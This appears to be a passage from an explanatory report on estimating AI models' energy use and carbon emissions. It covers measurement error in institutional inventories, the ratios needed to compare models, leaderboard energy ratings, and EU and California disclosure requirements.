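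The model estimates the university's use at 17.3 MWh a year, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. The simple method would give about 5.1 MWh, which is probably too low but falls inside that range, so it could be right for a particular university. At 350 g/kWh, the difference is about 4 tons of CO2eq, which hardly matters in an inventory of 20,000 tons. Garland and Heneghan themselves argue that coarse estimates are useful for planning.

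How accurately an institution needs to measure its computing emissions depends on their share of its total emissions. If computing makes up 1% of the reported total but its emissions are really 3.4 times the reported figure, the total is 2% too low. If computing makes up 30%, the same error makes the total 42% too low, and the institution should get meter readings. The dashboards of the large cloud providers help only in part, because they don't separate the emissions of individual AI models from those of a customer's other work.

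Comparing models is the most demanding of these uses. Suppose each figure could be too high or too low by the same percentage. The larger figure must then exceed the smaller by a certain ratio before a reader can be sure which model used more:

| Possible error of each figure | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 ÷ 0.95 = 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.20 ÷ 0.80 = 1.50 |
| 40% | 1.40 ÷ 0.60 = 2.33 |

A difference of 11% in GPU energy can be enough to tell which of two models uses more, if the figures come from GPU sensors. With static estimates as poor as Fischer's, even a model that appears to use twice as much energy as another might use less. Smaller differences are meaningful if both estimates have the same bias, but static estimates are often too high for one model and too low for another.

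Broad categories suit rough figures better than exact rankings. Hugging Face's leaderboard gives models star ratings based on the GPU energy they use for a particular task, and divides text generators into three classes by size. Two models with different ratings may still use nearly the same energy if both are close to the boundary. The stars also depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, so a model card that quotes them should give the leaderboard's date.

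Legal requirements can be stricter about the method than about the number. The EU's AI Act accepts an estimate of a model's energy use, so multiplying device-hours by TDP can be enough if the provider describes the calculation. California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, as passed in 2023, requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The protocol's accuracy principle doesn't allow a known bias to remain, so a company that knows its TDP estimates are too high would have to correct them.

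The EU's documentation form includes an energy figure for each model, but the public doesn't see it. The California law provides for public reports, but these cover the emissions of a whole company, so a company could comply without publishing a figure for any of its models.
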